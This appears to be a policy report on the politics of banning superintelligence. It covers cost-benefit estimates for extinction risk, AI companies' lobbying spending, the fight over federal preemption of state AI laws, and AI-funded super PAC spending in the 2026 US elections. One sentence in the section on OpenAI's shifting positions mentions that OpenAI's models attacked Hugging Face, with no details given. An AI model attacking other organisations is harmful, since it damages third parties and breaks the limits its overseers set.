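Advocates of a ban compare its cost with the chance that superintelligence kills everyone. Sytsma calculated that the other benefits of keeping AI as a tool, such as safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP to make up for the lost growth up to 2045. The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk. He called this threshold relatively modest, since preventing extinction might be worth an infinite amount. But an infinite value would justify banning anything with the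 slightest chance of ending humanity, so a finite one is more useful.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones puts a finite value on reducing extinction risk, based on how the US government already values lives. He told Gilson (2026) that regulators generally value a life at about $10 million, so sparing one person a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000. GDP per person is about $86,000. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth about 1.16 years of GDP to Americans alive today, even without counting future generations.

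Together, the two calculations imply that giving up AI agents until 2045 would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by 1.0 to 2.4 percentage points. If the lost growth continues to matter after 2045, Sytsma's figures rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of GDP, and the required reduction rises to between 2.1 and 6.6 points. Using the first range, someone who puts the extinction risk from superintelligence at 10% should accept a ban that would remove a quarter of that risk, while someone who puts it at 0.5% should reject even a ban that would work perfectly.

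How much a ban reduces risk depends on how dangerous superintelligence is and on whether the ban works. If another country built it, Americans would pay most of the cost and get little of the protection. Jones ran 10 million simulations of how much the United States should spend on reducing AI risk, and the best amount averaged slightly more than 8% of GDP. In about a third of the simulations, it was zero, because the risk was negligible or spending would not have reduced it. The calculation leaves out people whom more advanced AI might have saved from disease.

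The short-run cost is much easier to justify. A loss of 1.2% of GDP is about $1,000 per person. If a life is valued at $10 million, that would be worth paying to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 10,000. Governments have accepted larger losses to reduce smaller dangers. Jones estimates that the United States gave up around 4% of GDP at the height of the Covid pandemic to slow a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it infected, though by then voters could see people dying of it.

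## What do AI companies lobby for, and how often do they win?

AI companies usually do well when they need a president to act alone or a legislature to do nothing, but they have done badly when they needed Congress to pass a law. Their biggest campaign, to stop American states from regulating AI, failed twice in Congress in 2025 even though the White House supported it. Fighting a superintelligence ban would be easier, because they would only have to stop a bill.

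### What lobbying reports leave out

In the United States, companies that employ lobbyists must report to Congress every three months how much they spent, who lobbied for them, which subjects and bills were discussed, and which chambers or agencies were contacted. They don't have to say which officials they met or which side they took. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) adds that the amounts don't show whether the lobbying worked.

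The reports also don't divide the money by subject. Meta's lobbyists work on child safety and privacy as well as AI, and outsiders can't tell how much the company spends on each. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated spending on AI lobbying by adding up what outside lobbying firms earned for AI-related work, which came to almost $130 million in 2025. That may be too high, because the firms often lobbied for the same client on other subjects and the search terms included robotics and smart glasses. But the total also leaves out companies' own lobbyists, so it may be too low.

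Some influence doesn't appear in lobbying filings. The defence company TurbineOne pays a lobbying firm for advice on how to talk about AI, but neither has to disclose the fee because the firm isn't registered to lobby for TurbineOne. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia also sit on a White House advisory council on AI, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One campaigns against the influence of money in politics, but takes its spending figures from the official filings.

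Britain requires much less disclosure. Its register covers consultants who lobby for clients but not companies' own staff, and it gives no amounts. In the European Union's register, companies estimate their yearly lobbying costs. The best-documented European case is from 2022, when OpenAI argued in a paper for EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself a high-risk system. Time magazine obtained the paper in 2023 and reported that the version of the EU's AI Act then before legislators did not treat general-purpose AI as inherently high-risk. Google and Microsoft had already argued for the same thing, so it is hard to say how much OpenAI's paper mattered.

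### How much the companies spend

The 2025 figures below are from Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, except Anthropic's, which is from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The 2026 figures are also from Issue One.

| Company | Federal lobbying, 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $6.0 million |
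| Alphabet | $16.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | $3.0 million |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |

These six companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, including 111 for Alphabet and 86 for Meta. Amazon is also near the top of the list. It spent $4.4 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

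The totals depend on the counting method. Axios puts Google's lobbying spending for the second quarter of 2026 at $3.57 million, less than Issue One does, probably because Issue One counts more of Alphabet's subsidiaries. Nvidia reports under the tax code's definition of lobbying, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the lobbying law's, so Nvidia's figures aren't strictly comparable with theirs.

OpenAI and Anthropic give the clearest view of AI lobbying because they have little business outside AI. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI spent $2.22 million on lobbying and Anthropic spent $3.53 million, according to a Financial Times report cited in PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). In the third quarter, OpenAI spent another $1.53 million and Anthropic $2.11 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington*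 (2026). Together they spent $9.4 million in the first nine months of 2026, compared with about $6.1 million in all of 2025.

Infobae's headline figure of $7.5 million for the third quarter comes from *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the news division of POGO, a watchdog group. The three companies' own filings add up to $5.8 million, which is the safer figure. That is about as much as Meta spent alone. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta's $5.9 million was the most of any large technology company that quarter.

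Investors and trade associations also lobby. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid outside lobbyists $1 million in 2025, more than three times as much as in 2024. Among trade associations, TechNet spent $440,000 in the second quarter of 2026 and NetChoice spent $60,000.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight, and the music industry has paid heavily for lobbyists to protect its copyrights from AI developers. Bloomberg Government found that one group representing songwriters and publishers paid registered lobbyists more in 2025 than Anthropic did. Olson's theory would predict this, since a few rights holders have a lot to lose. No industry stands to make comparable sums from a ban on superintelligence,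 so a ban's supporters can't expect similar help.

### The campaign to override state laws

Preemption is a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. Technology companies say they need it because complying with a different AI law in every state would be slow and expensive. Critics reply that it would remove the only protections Americans have, since Congress has passed so little. The law firm Steptoe tracks a selection of bills, and in August 2026 its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed only one as enacted, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with sexual images published without consent.

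In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, who had led the effort to pass the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost. The Democrats were united against it, so only four of the 53 Republican senators had to join them.

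The companies tried again that autumn to secure preemption through the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that an organisation linked to the super PAC Leading the Future announced $10 million of advertising for a single national standard. Meta, OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had argued for preemption, Insurance Journal reported, and the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, led the final push. Members of the defence committees resisted, and the House majority leader conceded that the bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption.

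Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025. It set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose laws it considered onerous. A president can't repeal a state law, although Issue One says the order imposed a moratorium on AI regulation. By June this effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States had also kept passing AI bills, including one in Connecticut in May.

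In March 2026 Republican leaders and the White House planned to attach preemption to a package of children's online safety bills, as PYMNTS's *White House, GOP Again Trying to Enact Federal Preemption* describes. In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, offered a compromise. For three years, their draft would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and pay for an independent audit every six months. Companies that failed to comply could have faced fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

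In 2025 the industry had asked for ten years without state laws and no new federal duties. A year later, the most promising bill offered only a three-year pause on some state laws, and it required audits in return. Labour unions and consumer groups still rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

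Then the Democrats won Congress. By 1 December they had at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, her later bill with Obernolte. Her new version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, which would set a national minimum but do little for a company that wants to escape California's rules.

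This matters to a superintelligence ban because a state could pass one too. California could forbid companies to train superintelligence there. Developers might move the work to Texas, but they would have to leave the state where many of their researchers live. The June draft would have blocked such a law for three years because it covered state rules on how companies train AI. Trahan's rewritten bill would probably allow such a law.

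### What happened to the state laws

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic obtained some changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

The following year he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it. Under the law, the company that made a model still decides whether to release it.

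New York's RAISE Act started out stronger. According to Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, the bill that reached Governor Kathy Hochul would have required safety plans and incident reports and banned the release of "high-risk models". Leading the Future, whose donors include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, began a multimillion-dollar campaign against the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores.

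Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, about a week after Trump's order against state laws, but only once legislators had agreed to rewrite it along the lines of California's. They cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the revised bill.

The RAISE Act's prohibition, which could have kept a product off the market, was the part of the bill closest to a ban, and it was removed. It is unclear whether lobbying was the cause. Hochul may have wanted New York's rules to match California's, or to avoid a fight with Trump. But the companies endorsed the law after the prohibition was removed, when it required them to describe their precautions.

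Illinois has since passed its own frontier safety law, SB 315. The June draft in Congress would have "federalized" all three states' laws, in the words of Trahan's office. Critics told Tech Times they couldn't see how this differed from abolishing them.

### Companies that want different rules

OpenAI's position on regulation has changed substantially. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to senators that the government license powerful AI models. In March 2025 OpenAI asked for relief from regulation in exchange for working with the federal government, and in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before releasing models would be disastrous. In September 2026, two months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, Reuters reported that the company was calling for mandatory national safety rules. This may reflect real alarm, but it is also consistent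 with wanting preemption, in which national rules would replace state ones.

Anthropic has supported regulation more consistently. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the ten-year moratorium in 2025, and the company clashed with Sacks that autumn. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* describes how its lobbying budget grew over the same period. But Anthropic also lobbies to protect its business. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, and its models went offline while it negotiated. Its lobbyists met officials at the White House, Commerce and the Treasury that quarter. The $1.97 million it reported does not separate spending on lobbying for safety rules from spending on getting its products back online.

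Nvidia mainly wants to sell chips. After months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, but the company has gained little from this so far. By May the government had approved almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia later halted H200 shipments to China. After a scandal over Huang's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the new defence bill. This fits the pattern Culpepper describes, since Huang got what he wanted while few voters were watching and was in danger of losing it when the issue drew their attention.

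Meta has fought hardest over children's safety. Issue One says Meta tried to insert complete legal immunity from child-safety and privacy claims into a Senate bill meant to protect children online. Zuckerberg disagreed with Amodei's call for a slowdown. ETV Bharat reported in September 2026 that Zuckerberg had implied the industry as a whole didn't need one.

### What they have said about a ban

None of the leading AI developers appears to have endorsed the Sanders–Casar bill or the Sobel bill. Amodei comes closest to the bills' concerns, but his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" (September 2026) instead proposes putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between governments. Under his plan, companies would still build more powerful systems, but later and with more checks. Altman also promised to accept outside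 evaluators.

Several companies have publicly set goals that the bills would outlaw. Meta named its main AI division Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025. In October 2025, OpenAI said it aimed to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, and both bills would restrict automated AI research. A company that had told investors about such plans would find it awkward to support a law against them, even if its executives were frightened.

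One reason a frightened executive might prefer a legal ban is that companies obeying the same law don't need an agreement with each other to slow down. If Anthropic slows down alone, it loses customers to OpenAI. If the two agree to slow down together, they could break competition law, because rivals aren't supposed to coordinate how fast they release better products. According to Infobae, OpenAI's lobbyists raised part of this problem in the third quarter of 2026, when they asked for antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors.

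But each company would want to choose what is prohibited. A developer that leads in AI research might accept a ban on superintelligence but fight the precursor rules because they would take away its lead, while a developer that is behind might strongly favor those rules for the same reason.

The latest lobbying reports contain almost no information about how companies are treating the American bill, because Sanders and Casar introduced it on 23 September, a week before the third quarter ended. The reports for October to December, due in January 2027, will be the first to cover a full quarter since then. A company that lists S. 5493 in its report will have lobbied on the bill, but the report won't show whether the company supported or opposed it.

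### How they would fight one

The best-known contests so far fit a pattern.

| Contest | What the companies involved wanted | Did they need a new law? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | A veto | No | Won |
| Ten-year moratorium on state laws (2025) | Passage by Congress | Yes | Lost |
| Preemption in the defence bill (2025) | Passage by Congress | Yes | Lost |
| Order against state laws (2025) | The president's signature | No | Won, with little effect by mid-2026 |
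| H200 chip sales to China (2025) | Government approval | No | Won, but Nvidia has halted shipments |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | A veto or a weaker law | No | Got the weaker law |
| Three-year freeze on state laws (2026) | Passage by Congress | Yes | Undecided, on worsening terms |

Seven contests are too few to estimate a success rate, and these are the ones that made the news, so the companies may have won many quieter ones. Congress also fails to pass most bills, regardless of who supports them, so the two defeats on preemption are weaker evidence of the limits of the industry's influence than the 99–1 vote suggests.

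The same difficulty would help the companies block a ban. They would need only 41 senators, and the new Senate will have 44 Republicans.

AI companies could also spend far more on lobbying than they do now. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about $1 on lobbying for every $5,800 of revenue. If a ban cost it 5% of its revenue, it would lose about $2.3 billion a year. Lobbying at ten times the present rate would cost about $79 million a year. Counting only one year's lost revenue, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a ban by 3.5 percentage points. The broad Sanders–Casar bill could cost Anthropic much more than 5%, because its precursor rules might cover the models Anthropic already sells.

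Companies' influence would not grow in proportion to their lobbying spending. Alphabet already has 111 lobbyists, and another hundred would mostly talk to the same people. The preemption campaign lost despite support from the president, the Republican leadership and the largest companies, partly because it threatened people who had power of their own. Attorneys general from 22 states and the District of Columbia pushed back against the administration's order, and some of Trump's supporters opposed it. A federal ban on superintelligence would not take power from the states, and most governors would have no reason to care about it, so its sponsors could not assume that preemption's opponents would join them.

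The industry's divisions may do more to help a narrow bill pass than a broad one. Casar's planned "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would not affect existing products, so a company such as Anthropic would have less reason to oppose it. But Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act is a milder alternative. According to Politico, it would require companies to disclose their work on recursive self-improvement and submit to audits. A company that wanted to avoid a prohibition could support her bill instead and truthfully tell legislators that it was asking for regulation.

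## Did AI money decide races in the 2026 US elections?

AI money may have decided one close Democratic primary in North Carolina, but there is no good evidence that it decided any race in November. In the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in Manhattan, supporters of stricter AI rules spent nearly twice as much as the industry's side and lost.

Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The two largest super PAC networks fought over how strictly to regulate AI and whether federal law should preempt state laws, not over a ban on superintelligence, so the results are only indirect evidence about a ban.

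### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its founders modelled it on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which had helped friendly candidates and attacked hostile ones in 2024. Leading the Future passes money to two other committees, Think Big for Democratic races and American Mission for Republican ones. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that compiles official filings, the network added a third arm, Building the Future, in October 2026 to support candidates who favour data centres. The network also has an affiliated nonprofit that doesn't have to disclose its donors.

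Four people gave $75 million of the $75.5 million that the lead committee had raised by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $12.5 million each. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has invested billions of dollars in AI start-ups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). All four would probably gain from preemption, the network's main aim.

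Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First to oppose Leading the Future. Public First's Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, and its Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans. A related nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts Anthropic's share at half, probably because it counts a further donation in July.

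*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections. But a nonprofit that uses Anthropic's money for non-election work can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. Most of those donors are anonymous, and the nonprofit doesn't have to name them. It supplied about three-quarters of the Jobs and Democracy PAC's funds. The network's named donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million, and several Anthropic employees.

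Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the outcome, because rules it already follows voluntarily would cost it less than they would cost a competitor that doesn't follow them. Molly White, the researcher who runs Citation Needed, said in an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) that the antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic".

Guardrails Alliance, a smaller super PAC, launched in June 2026 to counter the industry's groups. Meta planned to spend $65 million through its own super PACs, on state rather than congressional races.

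### Two Democratic primaries

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act, as its first target. Bores was one of many Democrats hoping to succeed Representative Jerrold Nadler in Manhattan, and he was not close to being the front-runner. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had helped Bores by making him better known.

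The network's first ads against Bores appeared in December. In March each side gave reporters a poll, and only Public First's showed Bores in the lead, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. Most of the money came later. The early figures below are from Transformer's *NY House District 12 Primary*, and the later ones are from its *Think Big* (2026) and *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026).

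| Committee | Spent by 4 June | Final figure |
|---|---|---|
| Think Big, against Bores | $4.17 million | $8.16 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores | $3.01 million | $15.03 million |

Two smaller groups had spent another $2.5 million for Bores by 4 June. On 23 June he came second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat.

Leading the Future got the result it paid for, and a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit suggested this was its highest-profile achievement. But if a dollar of advertising had the same effect on each side, the AI money as a whole should have helped Bores. Attack ads may work better than supportive ones, or voters may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI. Bores might also have finished lower if nobody had attacked him.

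Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. Unlike Bores, he supports a moratorium on data centres, so the industry may have spent $8 million to elect someone worse for its interests. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, made this point after the primary. In an article reposted by the advocacy group Encode AI, he said it wasn't "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

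The victory also had drawbacks. Bloomberg reports that Brockman withdrew from a planned second donation of $25 million, about three times what the network spent against Bores, after OpenAI employees protested about the race. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to the network, distanced himself from it in October. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that the campaigns also made AI a more visible issue for voters. If Culpepper is right that business loses influence as voters pay more attention, the industry's ads may have reduced its influence.

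The North Carolina primary in March is the better example of a race that money may have decided. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $1.62 million to support Representative Valerie Foushee, who beat Nida Allam by just over 1,000 votes. A fundraising appeal reposted in Salisbury CND's *We have a plan to expose the dark-money tricks upending our elections* (2026) claims that AI money "almost surely decided the race". The appeal sought donations to investigate such spending, which was a reason to exaggerate. But if the ads persuaded even 600 of Allam's supporters to switch to Foushee, they changed the result.

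Bernie Sanders, the Senate sponsor of the superintelligence ban, had endorsed Allam, so the network that wants stricter AI rules may have kept one of his allies out of Congress. Foushee has since promised federal transparency and technical standards for AI, which are much weaker measures than a ban.

### How much the networks spent

News organisations have published very different totals, mostly because they count different things.

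| Total | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| $27.4 million | Leading the Future, primaries only | TechCrunch |
| $50.7 million | Both networks, primaries only | Sledge, in The Intercept |
| At least $54 million | Leading the Future, whole election cycle | Bloomberg |
| More than $63 million | Public First, whole election cycle | Bloomberg, using Public First's own figure |

The figures for the two networks add up to Sledge's total of $50.7 million for the primaries. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* relays TechCrunch's figure of $27.4 million for Leading the Future. Citation Needed's *Public First* gives $23.3 million for the other network in October, before it spent much on the general election.

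Super PACs must report independent expenditures to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). These are mostly ads, mailings and messages that support or oppose a federal candidate. By the end of November, Leading the Future's three arms had reported about $37.6 million. Public First's two party arms had reported $26.4 million, including the amounts in Transformer's *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026). These are the best figures for comparing the networks because both report under the same rules.

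Bloomberg's larger totals probably include other kinds of spending, such as staff, polling, state races and transfers to other groups. For example, Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that Leading the Future gave $3 million to a state committee in Florida. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener in California. The $63 million figure for Public First is more than twice what its party arms reported, and outsiders can't check the rest if it passed through the nonprofit.

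Leading the Future said that its whole network had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS. The lead committee's FEC filing for that period lists $50.1 million in contributions. The larger number includes money raised by affiliated nonprofits and other committees, and it may also include pledges, which can fall through, as Brockman's planned donation did.

The spending total for the Bores race depends on the date of the filings used. Sledge's total of $21.3 million matches the filings available in October, when Jobs and Democracy PAC's share was $13.2 million. The PAC's later figure of $15.03 million raises the total to $23.2 million.

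### What happened in November

Both networks largely avoided close races in the general election. Sledge calculated on 29 October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election ($37.6 million minus the primary figure), roughly half of it on one candidate.

Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina was a Republican whom Trump had handpicked for a state he won by 18 points in 2024. American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million on her in the last weeks of the campaign, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*. Later filings raised the total to $5.2 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Annie Andrews, the Democrat who defeated her, called her "Data Center Darline".

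Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you". It didn't save Graham, but the network gave her so much because she was already in trouble. She might have lost by more without the money, so her defeat can't show that it was useless or that it hurt her.

Public First's side could point to two prominent winners who will enter the House in January: Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety laws, and Manny Rutinel, who had sponsored AI regulation in Colorado's legislature. Rutinel made his record on AI central to his campaign, and Public First spent $599,445 against his opponent, the Republican incumbent Gabe Evans. Their victories don't show that voters want a ban, since the laws they wrote require precautions and disclosure.

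Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against two candidates, the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez and the Montana Republican Aaron Flint. Both lost.

### Why the success rates are misleading

Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates. When Bloomberg counted shortly after the election, 41 of them (85%) had won and two races were still undecided. Public First backed 17 candidates, of whom 10 (59%) won. Leading the Future, which was on the industry's side, had the higher success rate mainly because it backed safer candidates.

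Suppose a super PAC supports 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It should expect about 43 of the 48 to win, or 90%, even if its money has no effect. If it adds another 40 safe candidates, its expected success rate rises to 94%. A group that wants to look powerful can therefore get a high success rate by spending small amounts on candidates who are already likely to win.

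*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that candidates backed by Fairshake, a crypto industry super PAC, won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to losing causes.

Leading the Future also supported many safe candidates, including some with little record on AI. Both it and Public First spent money on Kevin Hern, a Republican Senate candidate in Oklahoma, according to Transformer's *OK Senate*. If he won, both groups could count him as a success, though they want different laws.

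A fairer test would leave out safe seats, so the next table covers general-election races that reporters described as close or surprising. Some of the networks' support came in the primaries.

| Race | Leading the Future's candidate | Public First's candidate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R) | | Lost |
| Mississippi Senate | Cindy Hyde-Smith (R) | | Apparently lost |
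| Montana House | Aaron Flint (R) | | Lost |
| North Carolina House | Laurie Buckhout (R) | | Lost |
| Florida House | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado House | | Manny Rutinel (D) | Won |
| Pennsylvania House | | Bob Brooks (D) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

Hyde-Smith's race was one of the two that Bloomberg listed as undecided. The Democrats' later total of 56 Senate seats implies that she lost.

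By this count, Leading the Future won one race out of five and Public First won three out of four, the opposite of what their overall win rates suggest. But the table is too small and selective to rank the networks. Public First also backed several other Republicans who lost. A seat often looks competitive only after the favourite has lost it. For example, in the spring, Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* described Flint's seat as reliably Republican.

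Party explains the results better than AI money does. All three Democrats in the table won, and five of the six Republicans lost. The sixth, Ricketts, beat an independent. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points out that the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

A national swing this large can hide the effect of money. Suppose a Republican candidate would normally win by eight points. The national mood moves the margin 12 points against her, and a super PAC's ads move it two points in her favour. She loses by two points instead of four, but anyone looking only at the result would see that the super PAC's candidate lost. Without the national swing, she would have won by ten points, and the same ads might have appeared to produce the whole margin.

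Ohio comes close to showing this. In 2024 the crypto industry spent $40 million to help defeat the Democratic senator Sherrod Brown. He lost by 3.8 points, and Fairshake took credit. In 2026 the industry spent $64 million to keep him from returning, and he won by 4.2 points with almost all the votes counted, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms*. Brown faced a different opponent the second time, but the simplest explanation is that 2024 was a good year for Republicans and 2026 was a terrible one.

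To estimate how the AI money affected results, researchers would need to compare candidates who received it with similar candidates in similar districts who did not. Primaries are more promising for this comparison than general elections because the candidates belong to the same party. The networks also spent most of their money in primaries.

### Whether the money frightens legislators

A super PAC can influence Congress without changing who gets elected. Suppose a representative wants to co-sponsor a ban but expects an industry group to spend $8 million against her if she does. If she works on something else instead, the group has kept her from sponsoring the ban without spending anything.

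Leading the Future seems to have wanted this effect. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, said Bores was its first target but would not be the last, according to the Arabic newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed. An unsigned article reposted by The Greek Courier (2026) reports that operatives in both parties thought every campaign in a competitive primary had to take the group's money into account. This is evidence that people noticed the threat, but the operatives were anonymous and nobody says they changed a vote.

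AI groups may gain more influence by supporting friendly candidates than by attacking opponents. Matt Sledge of The Intercept (2026) observed that AI, crypto and gambling groups run ads about subjects unrelated to their industries and expect the winners to remember who helped them. Representative Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 of support from Leading the Future, stressed "preserving American innovation and competitiveness" after the election, though he may have held that view before receiving the support.

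Other candidates they backed have been less helpful to the industry. Think Big spent $1.13 million supporting Ben McAdams of Utah, who called for federal guardrails and warned that AI could "destroy our kids". Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who later supported state AI regulations that the group's donors opposed.

None of these accounts names a legislator who abandoned a position after an attack or a credible threat. Some may still have been deterred, since a representative who decides not to propose a bill leaves no record of the decision. But several politicians have taken a harder line. Greg Casar, the ban's House sponsor, called protection from "AI billionaires" a top priority for the new majority. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told Bloomberg that members would now fear voters more than pro-AI spending.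 In the election, most voters told pollsters that AI would do more harm than good.

Jacquez works for a progressive advocacy group, so he also hopes his prediction comes true. Even if he is right, a ban would need 60 votes in the Senate, so a threat that changed no Democrat's mind could still stop it by keeping a handful of Republicans from supporting it. Jesse Hunt, the spokesman for Leading the Future, pointed to the 60-vote rule after the election.

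The 2026 elections were a poor test of whether AI money deters support for a *ban*. Sanders and Casar introduced their bill when almost all the primaries were over and incumbents had little time left to sign on before the election. The first real test will be the 2028 primaries, after legislators have had a chance to sponsor the bill or vote on a version of it.

Leading the Future says it will keep spending in 2028, and Guardrails Alliance says it will oppose candidates whom the AI industry supports. Carson expects that by then politicians in both parties will have to take a critical position on technology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, but donors could change their tactics rather than give up. The industry could spend far more if it decided that a ban was a serious threat. The $37.6 million that Leading the Future's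 arms spent on federal races is less than a tenth of what Elon Musk spent on the 2026 elections.

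## Can governments that invest in AI be expected to ban its most advanced form?

The US and British governments probably won't ban superintelligence soon, but their investments are not the main reason. The US government owns shares in several chipmakers but, as far as published records show, in none of the leading AI developers. Its Intel stake, by far the largest, is worth about 2% of one year's budget deficit. Officials in both countries have argued that stopping AI at home would not stop it elsewhere, and this belief is a bigger obstacle to a ban than the shares.

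### Promoter, shareholder, customer and regulator

A government promotes AI when it offers money, land or electricity to the companies that build it. A minister who has promised voters growth from AI would have to explain why she now wanted to ban part of it, which could embarrass her even if the state had invested no money.

A government that owns shares in a company or has lent to it loses money if a ban lowers the company's value. This loss is the easiest to estimate.

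A government that buys AI would lose products under a ban. If the ban covered only superintelligence, an army could keep using its present models, but it would have to give up the better ones it was expecting and would worry that an enemy might get them. The army might ask for an exemption, which would let the state build what the law was meant to prevent.

A regulator has the least to lose from a ban, which would probably give it more staff and power. But the regulator would take some of the blame if companies moved abroad.

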